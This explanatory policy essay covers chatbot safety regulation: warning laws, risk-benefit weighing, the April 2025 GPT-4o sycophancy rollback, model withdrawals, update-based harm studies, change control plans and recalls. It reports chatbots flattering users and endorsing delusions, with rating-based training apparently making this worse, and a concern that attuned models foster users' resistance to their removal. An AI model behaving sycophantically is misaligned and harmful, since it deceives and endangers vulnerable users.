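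A required notice that the user is talking to AI should survive a court challenge fairly easily, because it is true and undisputed. Health warnings are harder to defend when the science is unsettled. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, rejected the state's cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate. One international agency had classed the chemical as probably carcinogenic, but most regulators disagreed. The court also rejected California's softer wording, which acknowledged the disagreement.

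The sample warning about long conversations and delusions could face the same objection, because no controlled trial supports it. Better surveillance would therefore provide evidence for defending a warning in court as well as for deciding what it should say.

A warning's size can also affect whether a court allows it. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit blocked a San Francisco rule requiring warnings to fill 20% of certain advertisements for sugary drinks, partly because evidence suggested that a smaller warning would work. A line at the start of a chat would be easier to justify than a message that repeatedly covered the screen.

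Defenders of warnings can cite a 2018 case in which the Supreme Court ruled against notices at pregnancy centres but said it was not questioning health and safety warnings long considered permissible. That statement helps protect drug labels, but a company would argue that chatbot warnings are too new to qualify. It could cite a Colorado case from November 2025, in which a federal judge temporarily blocked compulsory notices to young people about the health effects of social media.

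Courts have sometimes been more willing to allow age checks than warnings. Texas required pornography sites to check users' ages and display health warnings. A federal appeals court allowed the checks in 2024 but kept the warnings blocked, and the Supreme Court upheld the checks in 2025. That decision concerned sexual material that states may keep from children, so it gives less support to restrictions on ordinary conversation.

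Requiring risk assessments and reports can also raise free-speech problems. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a California requirement that online businesses assess whether children might see harmful content, because the requirement made them give opinions on contested questions. Adam's Law might be easier to defend because it concerns harm from the company's own product. Reporting the number of crisis referrals involves even less opinion.

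Rules about what a chatbot may write to a child also raise the question of whether its output is protected speech. Character.AI argued that it was in the Florida mother's lawsuit over her son's suicide. In May 2025 the judge declined to accept that argument at such an early stage of the case. If other courts accept it, the limits on flattery and emotional reliance in Adam's Law will be more vulnerable to legal challenge than its reporting channels.

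## What should follow a confirmed signal when a chatbot has no set use and keeps changing?

When a drug regulator confirms that a medicine causes harm, it weighs the risk against the benefit in the approved use to decide whether to relabel, restrict or withdraw the medicine. The bowel drug alosetron shows how much this decision depends on the use. The FDA approved it in February 2000 for women with irritable bowel syndrome whose main symptom was diarrhoea. The manufacturer withdrew it that November, after some patients had developed severe constipation or lost blood flow to part of the bowel, and several had died. Patients who had found no other effective treatment asked for it back. In 2002 the FDA let it return, but only for women with severe symptoms that other treatments had not relieved.

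The FDA could find that compromise because alosetron treats one condition, and the women who risk harm from it are the same women who benefit. A general-purpose chatbot has no approved use. In one afternoon the same model may fix a student's code, comfort a widower and agree with a man who thinks his neighbours are tracking him. The man who fears his neighbours does not benefit from the help the student got, so subtracting total harms from total benefits would not show whether the chatbot was acceptable for him.

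### Weighing a fix instead of the whole product

A regulator could ask whether a particular change would do more good than harm, which doesn't require putting a value on ChatGPT as a whole. Suppose investigators confirm that a chatbot's memory of earlier chats reinforces delusions. In this invented example, memory seriously harms 100 users a year and saves 2 million from repeating themselves. Turning it off for everyone would prevent all 100 harms, but 2 million people would have to repeat themselves. Leaving it on, but ignoring earlier chats whenever a user describes a plot or a special mission, might prevent 60 harms and inconvenience 50,000 people.

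There are several ways to define the change.

| Judge by | Possible response to the memory signal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Type of use | Ignore earlier chats in emotional conversations, but keep them for coding | One conversation can move from work to comfort and back |
| User group | Turn memory off for people who have had a delusion | The company rarely knows who they are |
| Feature | Turn memory off for everyone, or make it optional | Many people lose something useful |
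| Capability | Train the model to question implausible claims, with or without memory | An average improvement can hide rare, severe failures |

The type of use is the closest equivalent to a drug's indication, and benefit and harm are easiest to compare within it. But companies can change features and capabilities more directly than they can change how people use a chatbot. A sensible regulator would probably assess harm for each type of use, then order a change to the feature or capability responsible.

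*Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) develops the capability approach for hospitals. A hospital might use one model to summarise a patient's stay, write appointment notes and draft discharge instructions. All three tasks depend on the ability to summarise, so the paper proposes monitoring them together. In its example, the model occasionally leaves something out in each task, but too rarely to attract attention. When the hospital looks at the omissions together, it finds that they happen when the input text is too long. It can then shorten the text before giving it to the model, which fixes all three tasks.

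Suppose each of the three tasks normally produces 5 omissions a month and this month produces 9. Chance alone would produce 9 or more in a given task about 7% of the time. Together, the tasks produced 27 omissions instead of the usual 15, and chance alone would produce 27 or more only about 0.3% of the time.

The framework has eight families of capability, including translation, answering questions and safety guardrails. For each family, the hospital checks qualities such as accuracy, toxicity and sycophancy. A second language model screens the output, and people review whatever it flags. If one model has a fault, the hospital also checks related models, since many were trained on similar text.

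A chatbot company could adapt this by measuring how often its model accepts a false claim in health questions, relationship advice and business plans. However, none of the eight families covers companionship. A combined score could also mislead, because praising a mediocre poem and endorsing a delusion both count as sycophancy, and the first is far more common. Kellogg and colleagues accept that the riskiest uses will still need their own monitoring. Their method is good at locating a fault, but it doesn't determine whether the benefits justify tolerating that fault.

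### How much benefit is there to weigh?

The better evidence of benefit comes from chatbots built for mental health. In the Therabot trial, which involved 210 adults and four weeks of use, symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders fell more in the Therabot group than on the waiting list. Some of that difference may have come from attention and the expectation of help, which a waiting list does not provide. The researchers also monitored the conversations for signs of danger.

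*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomised trial of Flourish, a wellbeing app, at several institutions. Positive emotions improved more in the group that used the app, but negative emotions did not. That benefit is real, but it gives little reason to expect the app to help someone in despair.

Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues (2026), in *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*, followed users of the wellness chatbot Ash for four weeks and found preliminary signs of better day-to-day functioning. They compared users with their own earlier answers, but people often look for help when they feel worst, so some would have improved anyway. Hull works for the company that makes Ash. The study did look for a harm that few others have monitored, an inflated view of oneself.

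A regulator could not credit ChatGPT with these results, just as it could not approve one antidepressant based on another's trial. The evidence on ordinary companion use is weaker and more mixed. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) compared social media posts by companion users and control groups over time. Users' posts showed more signs of some kinds of distress, but users interviewed for the study also described feeling understood and practising social skills. Comfort may well be a benefit worth protecting, but nobody has measured it well enough to weigh it against a rare delusion or death.

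### The update that lasted five days

Sometimes the company acts long before anyone could finish such a weighing. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in detail the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released and reversed in April 2025.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Before release | Automated tests look good and a small sample of users like the update. Some expert testers feel that the model's behaviour is slightly off |
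| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI begins the release, and finishes it the next day |
| Weekend | OpenAI monitors feedback, and by Sunday it is clear that something is wrong |
| Late Sunday 27 April | OpenAI changes the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts to restore the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |

The testers were right, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and gave more weight to the favourable numbers. Those numbers came partly from thumbs-up ratings and usage, which measure whether people like an update but can miss harm. OpenAI had also added users' ratings to the signals it trained the model on, and it thinks this probably made the flattery worse.

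After release, much of the warning came from users' complaints, and AI experts and former executives also complained, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025).

A chatbot company can replace a model for all its users within days, but a drug company could not replace every tablet in the world that quickly. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. At a hypothetical rate of one serious injury per million users per week, the update would have caused about 360 injuries in five days, and about 8,700 if OpenAI had taken four months to act.

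The response was fast because one company detected the problem, judged it and fixed it, but this also meant that nobody outside could check whether the fix was sufficient. OpenAI said it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while before the update, so the version it restored was better but not known to be safe. OpenAI promised to test future updates for sycophancy, to let behaviour problems block a release even when they are hard to measure, and to announce smaller changes. Because these are its own procedures, OpenAI could change them again.

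### When the product disappears before the answer arrives

Few suspected harms are obvious at once, so a chatbot model may be changed or withdrawn before they can be confirmed. The FDA took about four years after dabigatran went on sale to understand its bleeding risks reasonably clearly. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that GPT-4o was available in ChatGPT for 641 days, 451 of them as the default model. OpenAI released five major updates to it in its first year. Its successors have had even less time. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* records that the GPT-5.1 models left ChatGPT in March 2026, about four months after their release.

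A company could therefore answer many confirmed signals by pointing out that the model no longer exists. That would be a poor answer if the replacement was built with similar data and training. A regulator could presume that a confirmed harm also applies to the next model until the company shows otherwise. This would extend Kellogg and colleagues' advice about checking related models.

Testing that presumption requires the old model. OpenAI removed the later version of GPT-4o from its developer service in February 2026. Wu notes that the latest fixed copy still available there dates from November 2024, before most of the well-known delusion cases. An outside investigator therefore cannot replay a conversation from the summer of 2025 on the model that produced it. Companies could keep withdrawn versions for investigators without offering them to the public, much as drug manufacturers keep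 samples of each batch.

### What withdrawal did to users

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users in August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5. Thousands of people protested within hours, and one student told OpenAI's chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, and gave paying customers the old model back.

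In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. Many also objected to having no choice. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they show what the protesters felt but not how common those feelings were.

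In September 2025, OpenAI introduced something closer to a restriction when ChatGPT began switching models during sensitive or emotional conversations, whichever model the user had chosen. In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave two weeks' notice that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, but given ChatGPT's audience, that could easily have been several hundred thousand people. OpenAI cited low use and improvements in newer models and did not mention harm, so this was not a safety withdrawal in the medical sense, even though the company had earlier said that GPT-5 reduced unhealthy emotional reliance compared with GPT-4o.

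The best evidence on such losses comes from *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which lists 30 times a company shut down, altered or restricted a chatbot that people used for companionship. For 19 of these, the researchers used software to classify the language in about 7 million Reddit posts and comments from the chatbots' own communities, covering the period from 90 days before the change to 14 days after it.

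After an average change, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10%. The odds that it expressed suicidal thoughts rose by an estimated 11.5%, but the 95% interval runs from a 1% fall to a 25% rise. If 2% of posts had expressed suicidal thoughts before the change, an 11.5% rise in the odds would bring that to about 2.2%. When the change took away something that sustained the relationship, such as a particular model or romantic roleplay, the odds of suicidal expression rose by a further 46% compared with other changes (interval 10% to 91%).

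These figures probably overstate the usual reaction. A change was listed only if it led to a documented backlash or cut off users' access completely. People who post in a chatbot's community are also likely to be more attached to it than most users. The software measured language and could not diagnose anyone. Still, safety or regulation was a reason for half of the 30 changes, so a regulator that orders a withdrawal should expect some distress.

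Users' distress at losing a model does not prove that withdrawing it was wrong. Patients who stop a sedative suddenly can become very ill, so doctors reduce the dose gradually. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who considered the attachment to GPT-4o a safety concern in itself, because a model that is good at emotional attunement can lead its users to fight its removal. Users' protests are therefore weak evidence that the model benefited them.

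Companies can ease the loss. Do and colleagues found that loneliness rose more when a company offered no practical help, such as a way to export conversations or temporary access to the old model. Companies offered none in 22 of the 30 cases. The paper also cites an experiment in which people warned before an AI interaction ended felt less loss than people who weren't. But gradual withdrawal keeps a harmful product in use for longer, so it would have been a bad way to handle the April update, though it would suit a model that fosters dependence over months.

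Some users will try to avoid the withdrawal. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes people who made their own substitutes before the deadline. These substitutes may lack crisis messages and parental alerts, and their conversations would not appear in ChatGPT's logs.

### Using an update to test for harm

Frequent updates also help investigators, because each one is a kind of experiment. If an update causes a harm, the harm should increase when the company releases the update and decrease when the company reverses it. The reversal resembles a dechallenge, but with millions of people at once.

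A simple comparison of the average before and after would mislead if the harm was already becoming more common. Do and colleagues used an interrupted time series, which first estimates the existing trend. In simplified form, the expected level on day *t*, counted from the change, is:

baseline + trend × *t* + jump + change in trend × *t*

The last two terms, the jump and the change in trend, apply only from the day of the change. The jump measures the immediate effect, and the change in trend shows whether that effect then grows or fades. The model also used posts from communities about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to account for events that affected everybody.

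Suppose a company's detector finds delusional conversations among 20, 21, 22 and 23 of every 100,000 users in four successive weeks. The trend predicts 24 in the fifth week, but the company updates the chatbot that week and the figure is 36. In the same week, the rate for a similar chatbot that wasn't updated is 11 instead of the expected 10, perhaps because of a documentary. Raising the first chatbot's prediction by the same 10% gives 26.4, so the excess after the update is 9.6 per 100,000, or about 36% above the adjusted prediction. Comparing the fifth week with the average of the first four would have given a rise of 67%. If the company then reversed the update and the figure fell to about 25, as the original trend predicts for the sixth week, the evidence that the update caused the excess would be much stronger.

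Such a comparison can still mislead if the company changes its detector at the same time or the update attracts different users. The second problem makes app reviews a particularly weak source. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (2026) matched reviews of Character.AI to the version available when people posted them but did not follow individual users, so different people may have written the reviews before and after each update.

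When a company quickly reverses a bad update, investigators also have little time to observe its effect on users' health. In a study that linked chatbot logs to the health records of a million users, only about four people would have a first psychotic episode in any five days, too few to detect even a doubling. Investigators would have to rely on an earlier and more frequent measure, such as the share of replies that endorse a delusion.

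Releasing an update to some users first avoids most of the problems with trends. OpenAI did this with the April update and compared the first users' ratings and usage with other users'. It could also have compared sycophantic replies, late-night use and signs of delusion in the same two groups.

### Approving changes in advance

The FDA lets manufacturers of medical software plan for changes after approval by submitting a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will test each one, and what could go wrong. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

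A plan for a prescription depression chatbot might allow updates to how it recognises a crisis. Before release, each updated version would have to catch at least 95% of the crises in a fixed set of test conversations and raise no more false alarms than the previous version. An update that added treatment for bipolar disorder would fall outside the plan and need a new review.

A plan with a sycophancy test could have stopped the April update, but a plan without one would have let it through with the regulator's approval, because the other results looked good. Venable's *The Mind, the Machine, and the Model Drift* (2025) explains that it is still unclear how specific a plan for generative AI can be, how far automatic updates may go, and how the label should describe them to users. Members of the FDA's advisory committee shared Public Citizen's worry that approval could become a legal shield,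 especially once a product had changed in ways the agency never reviewed.

Therapy chatbots may also run on another company's model. Kellogg and colleagues point out that a hospital may not know when its supplier has altered the model, and a device maker could have the same problem. The maker would need a contract that guarantees a fixed version or advance notice of changes.

ChatGPT poses a more basic problem because it has no set intended use. The FDA expects a device to keep its intended use under such a plan, and that use determines which tests matter. A company could still commit to a minimum set of tests for any major update, covering risks such as delusions, suicidal crises and eating disorders. A regulator would need a different legal basis to impose such a release standard.

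### Recalls and duties of care

Gaia Bernstein, a law professor at Seton Hall University, argues in *From Bans to Recalls* (2026), a Brookings Institution policy brief, that regulation should depend on a product's effect on health and no longer on what its maker intends. Under her proposal, new companion bots would need approval before launch, and their makers would have to show that the bots have working guardrails, do not encourage excessive use and do not displace human relationships. For bots already in use, the urgent need would be a power to recall them, backed by mandatory reporting.

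A recall can fix a product without removing it. American car makers now repair some defects by sending new software to the car under the road safety regulator's supervision, and Bernstein thinks the same approach would suit chatbots. The April reversal was effectively an unsupervised recall of this kind. Bernstein also notes that companies make most recalls voluntarily because they know the regulator could order one. A common minimum standard would help companies that want to be careful, since a less flattering chatbot may now lose users to a more flattering one.

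This solves the problem of intended use better than the medical device rules, and it allows action against a single feature. The requirement before launch is harder to defend, because no trial of practical size could show that a bot does not erode social skills over several years, and there is no agreement on how much friendship a bot would have to displace for that to be too much.

Bernstein also argues that proposed bans on companion bots for minors are really recalls, because a company can redesign the product and bring it back. This is only partly convincing. A recalled car serves the same purpose after it is repaired. But if a law prohibits any bot that simulates a human relationship with a child, a companion bot can return only if it stops simulating one, even if its maker has shown it to be safe. That may be the right policy for children, but it is a ban on a type of product, and legislators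 should defend it as one.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, opposes such bans. Its *Bans on AI Companions Hurt the Kids They Aim to Protect* (2025) argues that they would cut young people off from support available at any hour. Its *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) prefers parental controls, which can suit different families. Bernstein replies that children routinely get around such controls. She is probably right that they cannot be the only safeguard, because they depend on a parent knowing which chatbots the child uses. ITIF's point about lost support is harder to dismiss, given how users have reacted to past withdrawals, though ITIF assumes that the support is good.

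A duty of care would work through the courts. In *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation calls on Congress to require chatbot companies to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm to minors, test for such harm and publish the results. In the Brookings discussion *AI Companion Bots as a Public Health Issue* (2026), the health law scholar Sara Gerke suggested going further, with a fiduciary duty like a doctor's, because the company knows much more than a vulnerable user does.

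Under a duty of reasonable care, a court asks whether the company should have taken a particular precaution, so it need not decide whether ChatGPT does more good than harm overall. In a well-known 1947 formula, the American judge Learned Hand compared the cost of a precaution with the probability of the injury multiplied by its size. If a check on delusional conversations would cost $2 million a year and prevent ten injuries valued at $1 million each, leaving it out looks careless. Courts seldom do the arithmetic so literally, but the reasoning is the same as in deciding whether a fix is worthwhile.

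A duty of care would also make surveillance more useful, because a company could hardly claim that a harm was unforeseeable once a regulator had published a confirmed signal. But lawsuits take years and begin after someone has been hurt. Fear of lawsuits may also discourage companies from looking for harm, so the duty would have to include testing and reporting.

The company may also go bankrupt before the verdict. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 after facing claims over several teenagers' suicides. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, Disney has made an opening bid of $20 million for a licence to its technology and is hiring many of its staff. Injured families may struggle to recover damages from a bankrupt company, but a regulator with recall powers could still act against the next product built on the same technology.
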